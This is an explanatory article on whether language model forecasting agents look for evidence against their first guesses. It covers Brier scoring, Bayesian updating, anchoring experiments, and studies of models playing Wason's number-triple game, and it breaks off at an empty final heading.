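# Do language model forecasters look for evidence against their first guess?

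## How a language model makes a forecast, and what it would mean to confirm a first guess

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can put probabilities on future events. If asked whether a bill will pass by a certain date, a model can search the news and answer with a probability such as 30%. Researchers test this skill on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and on ForecastBench. ForecastBench is a public benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. Most of the questions are binary, meaning that the event either happens or doesn't.

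Many of these systems are forecasting agents, language models that choose their own searches, read the results and then give a probability. An agent usually has an estimate before it reads anything, and this first guess may influence what it searches for. The worry, as with people, is that it will look for evidence that supports the guess instead of testing it.

### One question from start to finish

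In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) traces how an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast one question from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question was whether WorldAtlas.com, a geography website, would display the "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed in January 2025. Murphy ran the agent after the outcome was known, with a search tool set to return only pages from before the forecast date.

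The agent works in a loop of at most ten steps. At each step the model picks an action and, in the same output, records its current belief: a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The action is often a web search, which returns up to ten short snippets. The full pages are saved to files, and the agent gets their content only on request, when a second, cheaper model summarises the chosen files following a prompt the agent has written. Once the agent has enough information, it submits a final probability. No formula connects the evidence to the probability; the model simply writes a revised belief after reading the results of each action.

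Murphy ran the agent five times on the WorldAtlas question, and every run began at 50%, which represented no information. In the second run, the estimate dropped to 5% around the first search, with the stated reason that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% after the agent found the executive order and the change to Google Maps' label. It stayed there for seven steps of inconclusive searching. The model then cut the estimate to 28% when it submitted its forecast. Its stated reasons were that WorldAtlas used static map images and that such sites take one to three years to update.

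No new search result triggered that last drop. Murphy reads the trace as showing that the model finally combined two concerns it already had material for. The other four runs missed the point about static maps. The five forecasts averaged 57%, so those four must have averaged about 64%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, and the answer was No.

Even in this simple case, it's not obvious which number to call the first guess. The 50% is a placeholder. The 5% is the first number based on reasoning, but Murphy describes it in one place as a sceptical prior and in another as a result of the initial search.

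Some other designs build in a first guess. The prompt in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tells the model to derive a base probability and then multiply its odds by a factor for each independent consideration. On market questions, Murphy's own agent can receive the current market price as a starting point. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, give their agent a "fold" tool. When the agent uses this tool, it writes its probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining leads into a summary, and the software deletes the raw search results. The agent then continues from the summary, including whatever lean it had when writing it.

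Systems also differ in how they combine several runs. Murphy takes a plain average by default. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, use several independent agents, each of which bases its next search query on the results of its earlier ones. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches to resolve them. A final statistical correction pushes the forecast away from 50%, because the underlying models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues call single runs unstable because an agent can miss a key fact, produce a random outlier, or anchor too heavily on a wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past).

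### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. On the WorldAtlas question, the second run scores 0.28², or about 0.08. The average of the five runs scores 0.57², or about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. One question proves little about an agent, so researchers average over hundreds.

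The score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score only by saying 30%.

Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index subtracts the square root of the mean Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In early 2026 the superforecasters on ForecastBench, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086. Its square root is about 0.29, so their index was about 71. The best language model systems scored about 68.

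A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of every question but has an index of 51, so an index of 71 doesn't mean that someone got 71% of the questions right. The index also isn't strictly proper, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction. On a single question it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence, but that incentive nearly disappears with ten independent questions.

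More recently, Chai and colleagues tested agents on 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket around the start of September 2026. Their best agent had a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the human reference forecasts, or roughly 62 compared with 63 on the index.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance will happen. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes how the Brier score can be split into components such as calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't.

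Murphy reports that 58% of ForecastBench's share-price questions have resolved Yes. A forecaster who answered 58% to each of them would be well calibrated on that set without having any idea which shares would rise. Similarly, an agent whose first guess was a sensible base rate could ignore everything it read afterwards and still have excellent calibration, but ignoring that evidence would weaken its discrimination.

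### What counts as evidence against a guess

Suppose an agent gives an event a 30% chance and searches for a report that would support it. If the event is going to happen, the search has a 60% chance of finding such a report. If it isn't, the chance is 20%, because some reports are misleading or premature. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new estimate both when the search finds a report and when it doesn't.

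| Search result | Chance if the event will happen | Chance if it won't | Overall chance | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a report | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 56% |
| Finds none | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 18% |

The overall chance of finding a report is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.32. Cases where the event happens account for 0.18 of this, so the probability of the event after finding a report is 0.18 / 0.32, or about 56%. If the search finds nothing, the probability is 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18%.

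The ratio between the two chances, here three to one, determines how far the estimate should move. If the search had been equally likely to find a report either way, the agent should have stayed at 30% whether or not it found one. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, notes that people often consider how likely a finding is if their favoured hypothesis is true, but not how likely it is if the alternative is true.

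Disconfirming evidence is evidence that is more likely to appear if the current leading answer is wrong than if it is right. When the forecast is 30%, the leading answer is No, so the report in this example is disconfirming evidence, even if nothing in it reads like a rebuttal.

An empty search is also evidence. It lowered the estimate from 30% to 18%, and an agent that ignores empty searches will end up with estimates that are too high. The second WorldAtlas run may have made this mistake, since its estimate stayed at 65% through seven steps of searching. The estimate should have fallen if a site about to redraw its maps usually leaves some trace, but 65% was fine if the searches would have found nothing either way. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), another forecasting agent, has a sensible rule for this. The agent may keep its probability unchanged if it has a justification, but copying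 the old number without engaging with the result doesn't count as an assessment.

The two new estimates in the table, weighted by their chances of 0.32 and 0.68, average to exactly 30%, the starting estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in his essay of that name. His example is the witch trials described by the priest Friedrich Spee in 1631, which treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. If one result would raise the probability of guilt, the opposite result has to lower it. So nobody can honestly plan a search that will, on average, make them more confident in a particular answer.

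So an honest forecaster should expect its next revision to average zero, because if it expects a net move in one direction, it should make that move now. In the example, the estimate is more likely to fall (68%) than to rise (32%), but the fall would be about 12 points and the rise about 26, so the expected change is about zero.

This lets outsiders check a forecaster without knowing the right answer. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squared changes in a series of probabilities and call the total "movement". For someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly until the outcome is known, expected movement is 0.25, whatever the evidence. The second WorldAtlas run went from 50% to 5%, 65%, 28% and finally, with the outcome, to 0. Its movement is about 0.78, three times the expected amount.

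That isn't enough to show that the run updated incorrectly. Augenblick and Rabin's proven cutoff for rejecting correct updating on a single series that starts at 50% is 2.69, though they suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. In their model, too much movement points to overreaction or neglect of the base rate, whereas strong confirmation bias produces too little. So if this run did update incorrectly, the error doesn't look like a bias toward its first guess.

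The rule applies to an agent only if its first guess is based on the information the model already has, and a placeholder of 50% isn't. For example, some ForecastBench questions ask whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%, which happens about one time in a hundred. An agent that starts at 50% on these questions should predictably move down almost every time.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and their neighbours

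Suppose an agent starts at 65%, runs ten searches and finishes at 65%. Several different things could be going on.

Anchoring is the pull of an early number on a later estimate, whether or not the number carries information. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for it by having a model play a manager who has to allocate a budget. One version of the prompt asks only for a percentage, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. A program generated the 87, so any shift towards it is a mistake. In forecasting, though, the early number often carries information. According to Murphy, submitting the market price gives a Brier Index of about 81.5 on ForecastBench's market questions, so an agent may be right to stay close to the price.

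Anchoring can occur without a search for evidence. Confirmation bias, as Nickerson defines it, is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, usually without being aware of it. A forecaster with this bias might look only where support is likely, or read a mixed article as favourable. Underreaction is different again, and means revising in the right direction but by too little. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, an underreacting forecaster ends up less certain than the evidence warrants, while one with strong confirmation bias ends up more certain.

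Looking for support is not always a bias. Positive testing, which means checking cases where one's hypothesis predicts a yes, can be a sound strategy. People tested this way in the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number-rule task. The search in the table was a positive test of the idea that the event would happen, and it was a good one provided the agent lowered its estimate when the search found nothing.

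Sycophancy is leaning towards an answer because the user seems to hold it. If someone tells an agent that WorldAtlas will surely change its maps and the agent then finds mostly reasons to agree, it may be favouring the user's belief rather than its own. Researchers can test for this by comparing how a model treats a guess from the user with how it treats a guess it produced itself. Xiao and Yu (2026) include both kinds of guess in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, though their experiments use fictional facts, not forecasts.

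Saying that a forecaster engages in motivated reasoning is the strongest claim, because such reasoning requires a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Nickerson separates motivated from unmotivated confirmation bias and points out that people treat evidence unevenly even when they have no stake in the answer. A one-sided search is therefore not enough to show that the forecaster wanted a particular answer. It is hard to say what stake a language model would have in the labels on WorldAtlas.

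### Where a first guess can bias the forecast

A first guess can distort a forecast from the start by influencing which queries the agent runs. An agent that expects a Yes may search for announcements of the change and never look up how the site makes its maps. In the second WorldAtlas run, the agent searched for the site's map technology at step nine of ten.

Murphy's agent then sees up to ten snippets and chooses which pages to read, so it can leave pages with contrary evidence unopened. The agent also writes the prompt for the model that summarises each page, and a leading prompt could produce a one-sided summary of a balanced article.

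Then the agent has to weigh what it has read. Xiao and Yu record these stages separately, noting what the agent searched for, which documents came up, which ones it opened and what it answered. With these records, they can distinguish an agent that never found the contrary evidence from one that opened it and still gave the wrong answer, which they couldn't do from the final answer alone.

A model can weigh the evidence fairly and still fail to revise its forecast, by listing a good objection under "evidence against" but leaving the probability unchanged. A design that deletes the raw results adds another risk, because an objection left out of the summary can't influence any later revision.

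The last step is to combine the runs. Averaging helps when runs make different mistakes, but four of the five WorldAtlas runs missed the same fact, and the average forecast was 57% for something that didn't happen.

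## How strongly the first number holds the later ones

A first guess can distort a forecast most directly by pulling later estimates towards it. Psychologists measure this pull with a standard experiment. In the classic version from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a number, either 10 or 65, and then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw 65 gave higher estimates than people who saw 10, as Valencia-Clavijo (2025) recounts in *Anchors in the Machine*.

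The anchoring index measures the size of the effect:

index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose anchors of 20 and 80 produce average estimates of 40 and 55. The estimates differ by 15 points and the anchors by 60, so the index is 15/60, or 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. To find out which anchor had the larger effect, researchers also need a control group that sees no anchor. If that group's average is 50, the low anchor lowered estimates by 10 points and the high anchor raised them by 5.

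A high index indicates error only if the anchors carry no information. If the two anchors came from a well-informed colleague instead of a wheel, an index of 0.25 might be too low.

### Numbers from outside

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran an early version of the experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, now several generations old. Their 62 questions came from a game in which people predict things like temperatures and share prices, so the experiment tested forecasting, though the models did no searching. Each prompt included a background fact, such as Tesla's share price at 1 pm the previous Tuesday ($334.34). Two other versions of the prompt added a low or a high number, here that day's lowest price ($326.00) or highest ($343.55). Each model answered every version 30 times.

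The higher hint went with the higher answer in all but 11 of Lou and Sun's 162 comparisons, but the size of the effect varied a lot. On one question the two hints were 600 apart, and the average answers differed by about 123 for GPT-4, 317 for GPT-4o and 399 for GPT-3.5. Dividing these differences by 600 gives indices of 0.21, 0.53 and 0.66. On another question, GPT-4's index was only 0.07.

Some of this movement was probably reasonable. On certain questions the hint was another player's prediction, and a model that has little information about next Sunday's weather in Ottawa should give some weight to a player who says 60°F. The 30 repetitions are also weaker evidence than answers from 30 people would be, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave the same number every time.

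Lou and Sun then tried having the models reason step by step, think about general principles first, reflect on their answers, or ignore the hint, but none of these remedies was enough. Giving hints from both sides worked better, but that may depend on how the hints were chosen. The midpoint between Tesla's low and high was within 50 cents of the price in the background fact, so a model that split the difference would land on a sensible answer. With two arbitrary hints, the midpoint would be arbitrary too, so splitting the difference wouldn't reliably help.

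Valencia-Clavijo used anchors that were clearly irrelevant. The prompt mentioned a roulette wheel that had landed on 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of UN countries were, for example, Asian or French-speaking. Further tests used other pairs of numbers, also 55 apart, because a model may have memorised the famous experiment. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each of six small open models assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then used these probabilities to compute a weighted average, rather than collecting answers. The higher anchor usually raised the average, by amounts that differed widely between models. The average can shift even when the most likely answer stays the same, so a model that repeats one number 30 times may still be responding to the anchor.

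In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for anchoring inside the network. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions and put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a low or high number, or a string of Xs in the control prompts. The answer options spanned the range between the two anchors, so the reported shifts can be converted roughly into an anchoring index. The index is about 0.25 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.34 for the version trained to follow instructions, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B.

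Owusu and colleagues ran each model with and without the anchor to find which parts of the network accounted for its pull. Sets of connections between components accounted for it much better than sets of individual components. The best method for connections had a recovery score of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is full recovery, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 for the matching method for components. Low and high anchors worked through largely the same connections. So there doesn't seem to be one "biased" component that an engineer could remove. Instruction training changed which connections mattered most, so a repair that works on one version of a model might not work on the next.

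In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that the more confident a model was, the less an irrelevant number moved its answer. Confidently wrong models resisted these anchors as well as accurate ones did, so a stable estimate doesn't show that an agent is well informed. The finding also suggests that anchors may affect forecasts more than answers about established facts, since a model often has no strong view about a future event.

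### A model's own earlier answer

In all of these experiments, the anchor came from someone else. A forecasting agent makes its own first guess, and that difference matters.

Researchers can erase a language model's memory of what it just said, which they can't do with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Google's Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice said to come from another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's choice, opposed it or was blank. The second prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Because the researchers had invented the adviser, they could test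 each of 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

The table gives the share of final answers that differed from the first answer, in this experiment and two variations on it.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
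| First answer presented as another model's | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer visible to it, and it became overconfident in that answer by an average of 21 percentage points. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

Gemma was doing more than copying its earlier answer. In a separate test, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected the wrong answer about three quarters of the time.

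In the last row of the table, the prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size, and showing that answer made no significant difference. In ordinary anchoring, any visible answer should pull later ones towards it to some degree. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect they found a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it.

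A good forecaster would do roughly the reverse. Another model's answer is new evidence, at least if that model is better than chance. But seeing its own answer gives a model no new evidence, so if it was 70% sure, it should stay at 70%. If its confidence rises, it is counting the same evidence twice.

But Gemma also gave too much weight to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, so the model should be 63% sure. With its first answer hidden, Gemma moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have on average. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than a coin flip, but Gemma switched in response to it more than half the time unless its initial confidence was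 above about 77%. Gemma gave advice that agreed with it close to the right weight, so Kumaran and colleagues argue that their results don't show confirmation bias, at least in this setting.

The two errors can offset each other. Gemma was about 9 points too confident in its first answer when it saw both that answer and opposing advice, but 30 points underconfident when it saw only the advice. Hiding the first answer, an obvious remedy for anchoring, therefore made the model's confidence less accurate.

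GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see. The version of the study that Kumaran and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 reports both effects across a range of models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that presenting a model's answer as the user's input when asking for its confidence improved calibration by up to 26%. The same method would be easy to test with an agent's earlier forecast.

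Newer models don't all behave like Gemma 3. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested three of them on 150 questions, partly in five-turn conversations where each model built on its own earlier outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 3 points, contrary to the prediction that confidence would rise, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. On open-ended questions, Claude's confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual and technical questions, though, all three models started at 98% or more, so their confidence had almost no room to rise. The models also stated these confidence levels in words, whereas Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, and the two measures can differ.

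*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning problems in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, also found large differences between models. In conversations where the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its initial answer 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48%, while Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5-mini did so 5% of the time or less. Some of these failures to update may come from misreading the new information rather than from attachment to the old answer. A model can revise its answer when it should and still ignore irrelevant updates. Gemma-4-31B ignored them as well as GPT-5.1 did, and each wrongly changed its answer on fewer than 1% of them.

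None of these tasks involved searching for news about a future event. In Kumaran's experiment, the first answer added nothing to what the model already knew, whereas an agent's estimate after six searches summarizes what it found. If the software has since deleted the raw search results, as it does in the agent built by Chai and colleagues, that estimate may be the best remaining record of some of the evidence, so the agent has good reason to stay near it. But the agent counts evidence twice if it treats the old estimate as further evidence alongside the findings that produced it.

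### Market prices as anchors

The market price is the most useful anchor available to a forecasting agent because it combines the views of many people with money at stake. Murphy puts the price in the agent's prompt and reports that this substantially improves forecasts on market questions. With the price, the agent had a Brier Index of 83.8 on 200 market questions, compared with 81.5 for the price alone. The difference could be due to chance, and on one of the two sets of questions the agent did no better than the price.

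Murphy also tested simpler versions of the agent, which were given the price and searched the web but didn't keep a written record of their beliefs. They did worse, scoring 78.9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.1 with Gemini 3 Flash and 80.4 with GPT-5.4. All three would have done better by copying the price.

An agent that has the market price and extra information can still forecast worse than the price alone. One likely reason is that the price already reflects much of what the agent finds. Suppose a favourable article comes out on Monday and traders push the price from 40% to 60%. On Wednesday an agent sees the 60% price, finds the article and raises its forecast to 75%. This counts the article twice, because traders had already taken it into account. Evidence should move an agent away from the price only if it is newer than the price or if traders have probably overlooked it.

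After the runs are finished, Murphy's system can also average their forecasts with the price on the log-odds scale, giving the price more weight when the runs' forecasts are further apart. If the runs average 70%, the price is 40% and the two get equal weight, the result is about 55%. But when Murphy tuned the system on ForecastBench, the best setting gave the price no extra weight, perhaps because the price was already part of every run's input.

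Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) instead withheld market prices "to prevent anchoring" in *TimeSeek*, a test of ten models on 150 markets from the US exchange Kalshi. That makes sense for a benchmark, since a model that can see the price can score well by repeating it. It also keeps the forecasts more independent of the market. The size of the models' errors was only weakly to moderately correlated with the size of the market's errors (0.19 to 0.41), which leaves some room to improve a forecast by combining it with the market price afterwards.

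The models couldn't see the market prices, so the results also show when their forecasts beat the market. Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 cases. Claude beat the market in 81% of these cases when the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% when it was above 90% or below 10%. These groups had 68 and 81 cases respectively, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

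Even the 20% may contain some information. If a price of 95% is accurate, the unlikely outcome happens only one time in twenty, so a dissenter who is right one time in five is right more often than the price implies. But that doesn't justify moving 20 points. An agent should stay close to an extreme price and can move further from one near 50%. The age of the market also matters. Shortly after a market opened, four of the ten models beat the price on average, and just before it closed none did.

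### When the pattern behind the number ends

Many questions have no market price, so forecasters start from history instead. That is usually sensible, but a past pattern is a good guide only while its causes persist.

FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that missed such a change. The question was whether the EU Council would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The Council had already done so in February, April, July and September. The agent gave a probability of 95% in each of two runs. The Council did not amend the sanctions again until March 2026, so each forecast got a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

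The September package was a comprehensive overhaul, timed to a legal deadline in mid-October. According to FutureSearch, the earlier amendments had been building up to that deadline, and once it had passed there was little reason to act again before the end of the year. The agent had found all of this. It wrote in its notes that the package was comprehensive, "potentially reducing the immediate need for further action". It then dismissed a pause because a pause "contradicts established patterns".

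That reasoning is circular, because the question was whether the pattern would continue. The agent had found the best argument against its forecast and written it down, but then weighed it badly.

The pattern didn't justify 95% in the first place. Four amendments in nine months is a rate of about 0.44 a month, or 1.1 over the two and a half months in the question. If amendments came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%. To reach 95%, the agent had to assume that the Council was keeping to a regular schedule, and the September package was a reason to doubt that assumption.

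FutureSearch gives two similar examples. In October 2025 the Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and an agent put the chance of a fall of at least 8% by the end of the year at 85%. It had noted that a midterm election was six days away and that the incumbent was ahead. An incumbent win would normally strengthen the currency. The peso rallied by about 10% the day after the vote and ended the year down about 5%. In the other case, an agent gave a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election there had done so since 2001. But an independent candidate was courting voters whom the closed primary had shut out, and turnout in that primary had matched turnout in recent general elections. In the general election, 2.2 million people voted.

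FutureSearch found these cases by looking through failed forecasts, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake. Some forecasts made at 95% should fail, and the reasons for a failure are easier to see afterwards. FutureSearch says the error is more common than its opposite, abandoning a pattern too soon, but it bases this on an impression rather than a count. It's also unclear whether the Iran agent settled on 95% before its research or only at the end. If it chose the number at the end, it relied too heavily on a historical pattern but wasn't protecting a first guess.

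## Do models choose tests that could prove them wrong?

The Iran agent had at least found the evidence against its forecast. Another agent might never find such evidence because it only runs tests that its first guess would pass. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since 1960 using a game about number triples, and researchers have recently had language models play it too. The models weren't forecasting, but the game records what a player believed before each test, which is hard to reconstruct from a forecast.

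### Wason's number game

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

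One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four triples fitted the rule, and she announced that it was to start with any number and add two each time. The last triple had shown that the numbers didn't have to be even, but all four went up in twos, so none could show that her rule was too narrow.

Another student found the rule on her first announcement, after nine triples. Five of them show how:

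| Triple | Fits the rule? | What the answer rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Nothing she had in mind |
| 2, 6, 10 | Yes | Numbers must go up in twos |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | Any three even numbers will do |
| 2, 6, 8 | Yes | The gaps must be equal |
| 1, 17, 23 | Yes | The numbers must be even |

Wason counted how many of each student's triples were incompatible with the reasons given so far and how many were compatible. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announcement was right. For the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, it averaged 0.24, or about one incompatible triple for every four compatible ones. Fifteen of those 22 hadn't tried a single incompatible triple. (One student never announced a rule.)

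A triple that doesn't fit a guess won't always refute it. Someone who believes the numbers go up in twos expects a No for 6, 4, 2, so a No is consistent with the guess. Only a Yes to a triple that doesn't fit the guess can show that the guess is too narrow.

### Language models play the game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the game to eight language models, all now at least a generation old. Three, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, played both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before answering, for a total of eleven settings.

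The model played 80 test episodes in each setting, each beginning with a triple that fitted four different rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and each of these was the hidden rule in a separate episode. The model stated a guess, proposed a triple, was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule and then guessed again, for up to 45 rounds. Unlike Wason's students, it was never told whether a guess was right.

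To classify each test, the researchers had a second language model turn the player's latest guess into a short program, then ran the program on the proposed triple. The test counted as compatible with the guess if the triple satisfied the program. A manual check agreed with 197 of 200 classifications. The guesses are less reliable than these classifications. When one model regenerated 100 of its guesses ten times each, the new guess agreed with the original about 82% of the time.

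| Setting | Rules found | Incompatible-to-compatible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extended reasoning | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| QwQ-32B, extended reasoning | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 73% | 0.66 |

In all eleven settings, the models ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. GPT-4o found the rule in nine episodes, and in all nine its first guess was already right. It did not find the rule in the other 71 episodes, despite 45 rounds of testing.

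Models tended to find more rules in settings where a larger share of their tests were incompatible with their guess, but extended reasoning doesn't fit that pattern. It raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, while the share of incompatible tests fell from about 33% to 12%. Success also rose and the share also fell for the other two Qwen3 models, so the gain from reasoning can't have come from running a larger share of incompatible tests. Perhaps the models without reasoning sometimes ran incompatible tests by mistake, for instance by proposing 9 as a prime, and reasoning removed those mistakes.

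### Two remedies from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods that had helped people with Wason's task. In Dual-Goal, the model looks for two rules, DAX and MED. DAX is the original hidden rule, and MED covers all other triples. The model states a guess for both, and the answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of Yes or No. Triples that would otherwise count as failures now fit a rule the model is trying to find.

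Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example triple, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether it fits the rule. If the example is in descending order, the model might try an ascending triple. The method comes from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023), which found that a short training session helped people discover the rule more often and sooner. In a later experiment, reported in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), the method nearly doubled people's success rate without increasing the number of triples they tested.

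In the language model experiment, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the six settings with extended reasoning. Across all eleven settings, the average was 32% with the ordinary prompt, 41% with Think-in-Opposites and 37% with Dual-Goal.

Think-in-Opposites didn't lower the success rate in any setting. Dual-Goal lowered it in three of the five settings without extended reasoning, and Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 33% to 10%. Part of that drop occurred before the model had tested anything. Its opening guess was right in 18 episodes with the ordinary prompt but in only 8 with Dual-Goal, so having to state two rules at once seems to have made guessing harder. With Dual-Goal, the model then found no further rules by testing.

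Even with extended reasoning, Dual-Goal helped with some types of rules but not others. Average success rose from about 14% to 72% on rules about sign, such as "all negative", but fell from about 65% to 57% on rules about number properties, such as "all prime".

The ratio may not be a good measure of how well models choose tests. In a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B's ratio from 1.0 to 2.0, but its success rate rose only from 77% to 79%. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

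### Training the habit into a model

A prompt affects a model only while it is in the context, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour permanent. They had a model play 1,600 training episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and collected its 72,000 test turns, including its reasoning. They then trained a model to produce the same turns when given the ordinary prompt.

After training on its own output, Qwen3-32B found 64% of the rules in the test episodes, up from 41%. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35%, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. Qwen3-8B reached 59% when trained on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites games and 44% when trained on that model's ordinary games, so much of the improvement came from having a stronger teacher.

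The researchers then tested the trained models on the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. The player has to work out which objects, called "blickets", switch on a machine, and whether it needs at least one of them, exactly one or all of them. After training on the number game alone, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, while Qwen3-8B's barely improved, from 32% to 34%. A Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the Blicket test did better for Qwen3-32B, at 86%.

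In mathematics, the result was the opposite. The models attempted hard competition problems, and after each wrong answer they were told it was wrong and could try again, up to five times. After training, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems on one test, up from 33%, and 40% on another, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B's gains were small and could have been due to chance.

So each transfer result holds for only one of the two models. The mathematics experiment also didn't include a comparison with a model trained on its own ordinary games, so the result could come from practice at long games in general rather than practice at testing opposites. A forecasting agent also usually isn't told that its first answer was wrong while it can still change it.

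### When a supporting test can refute a guess

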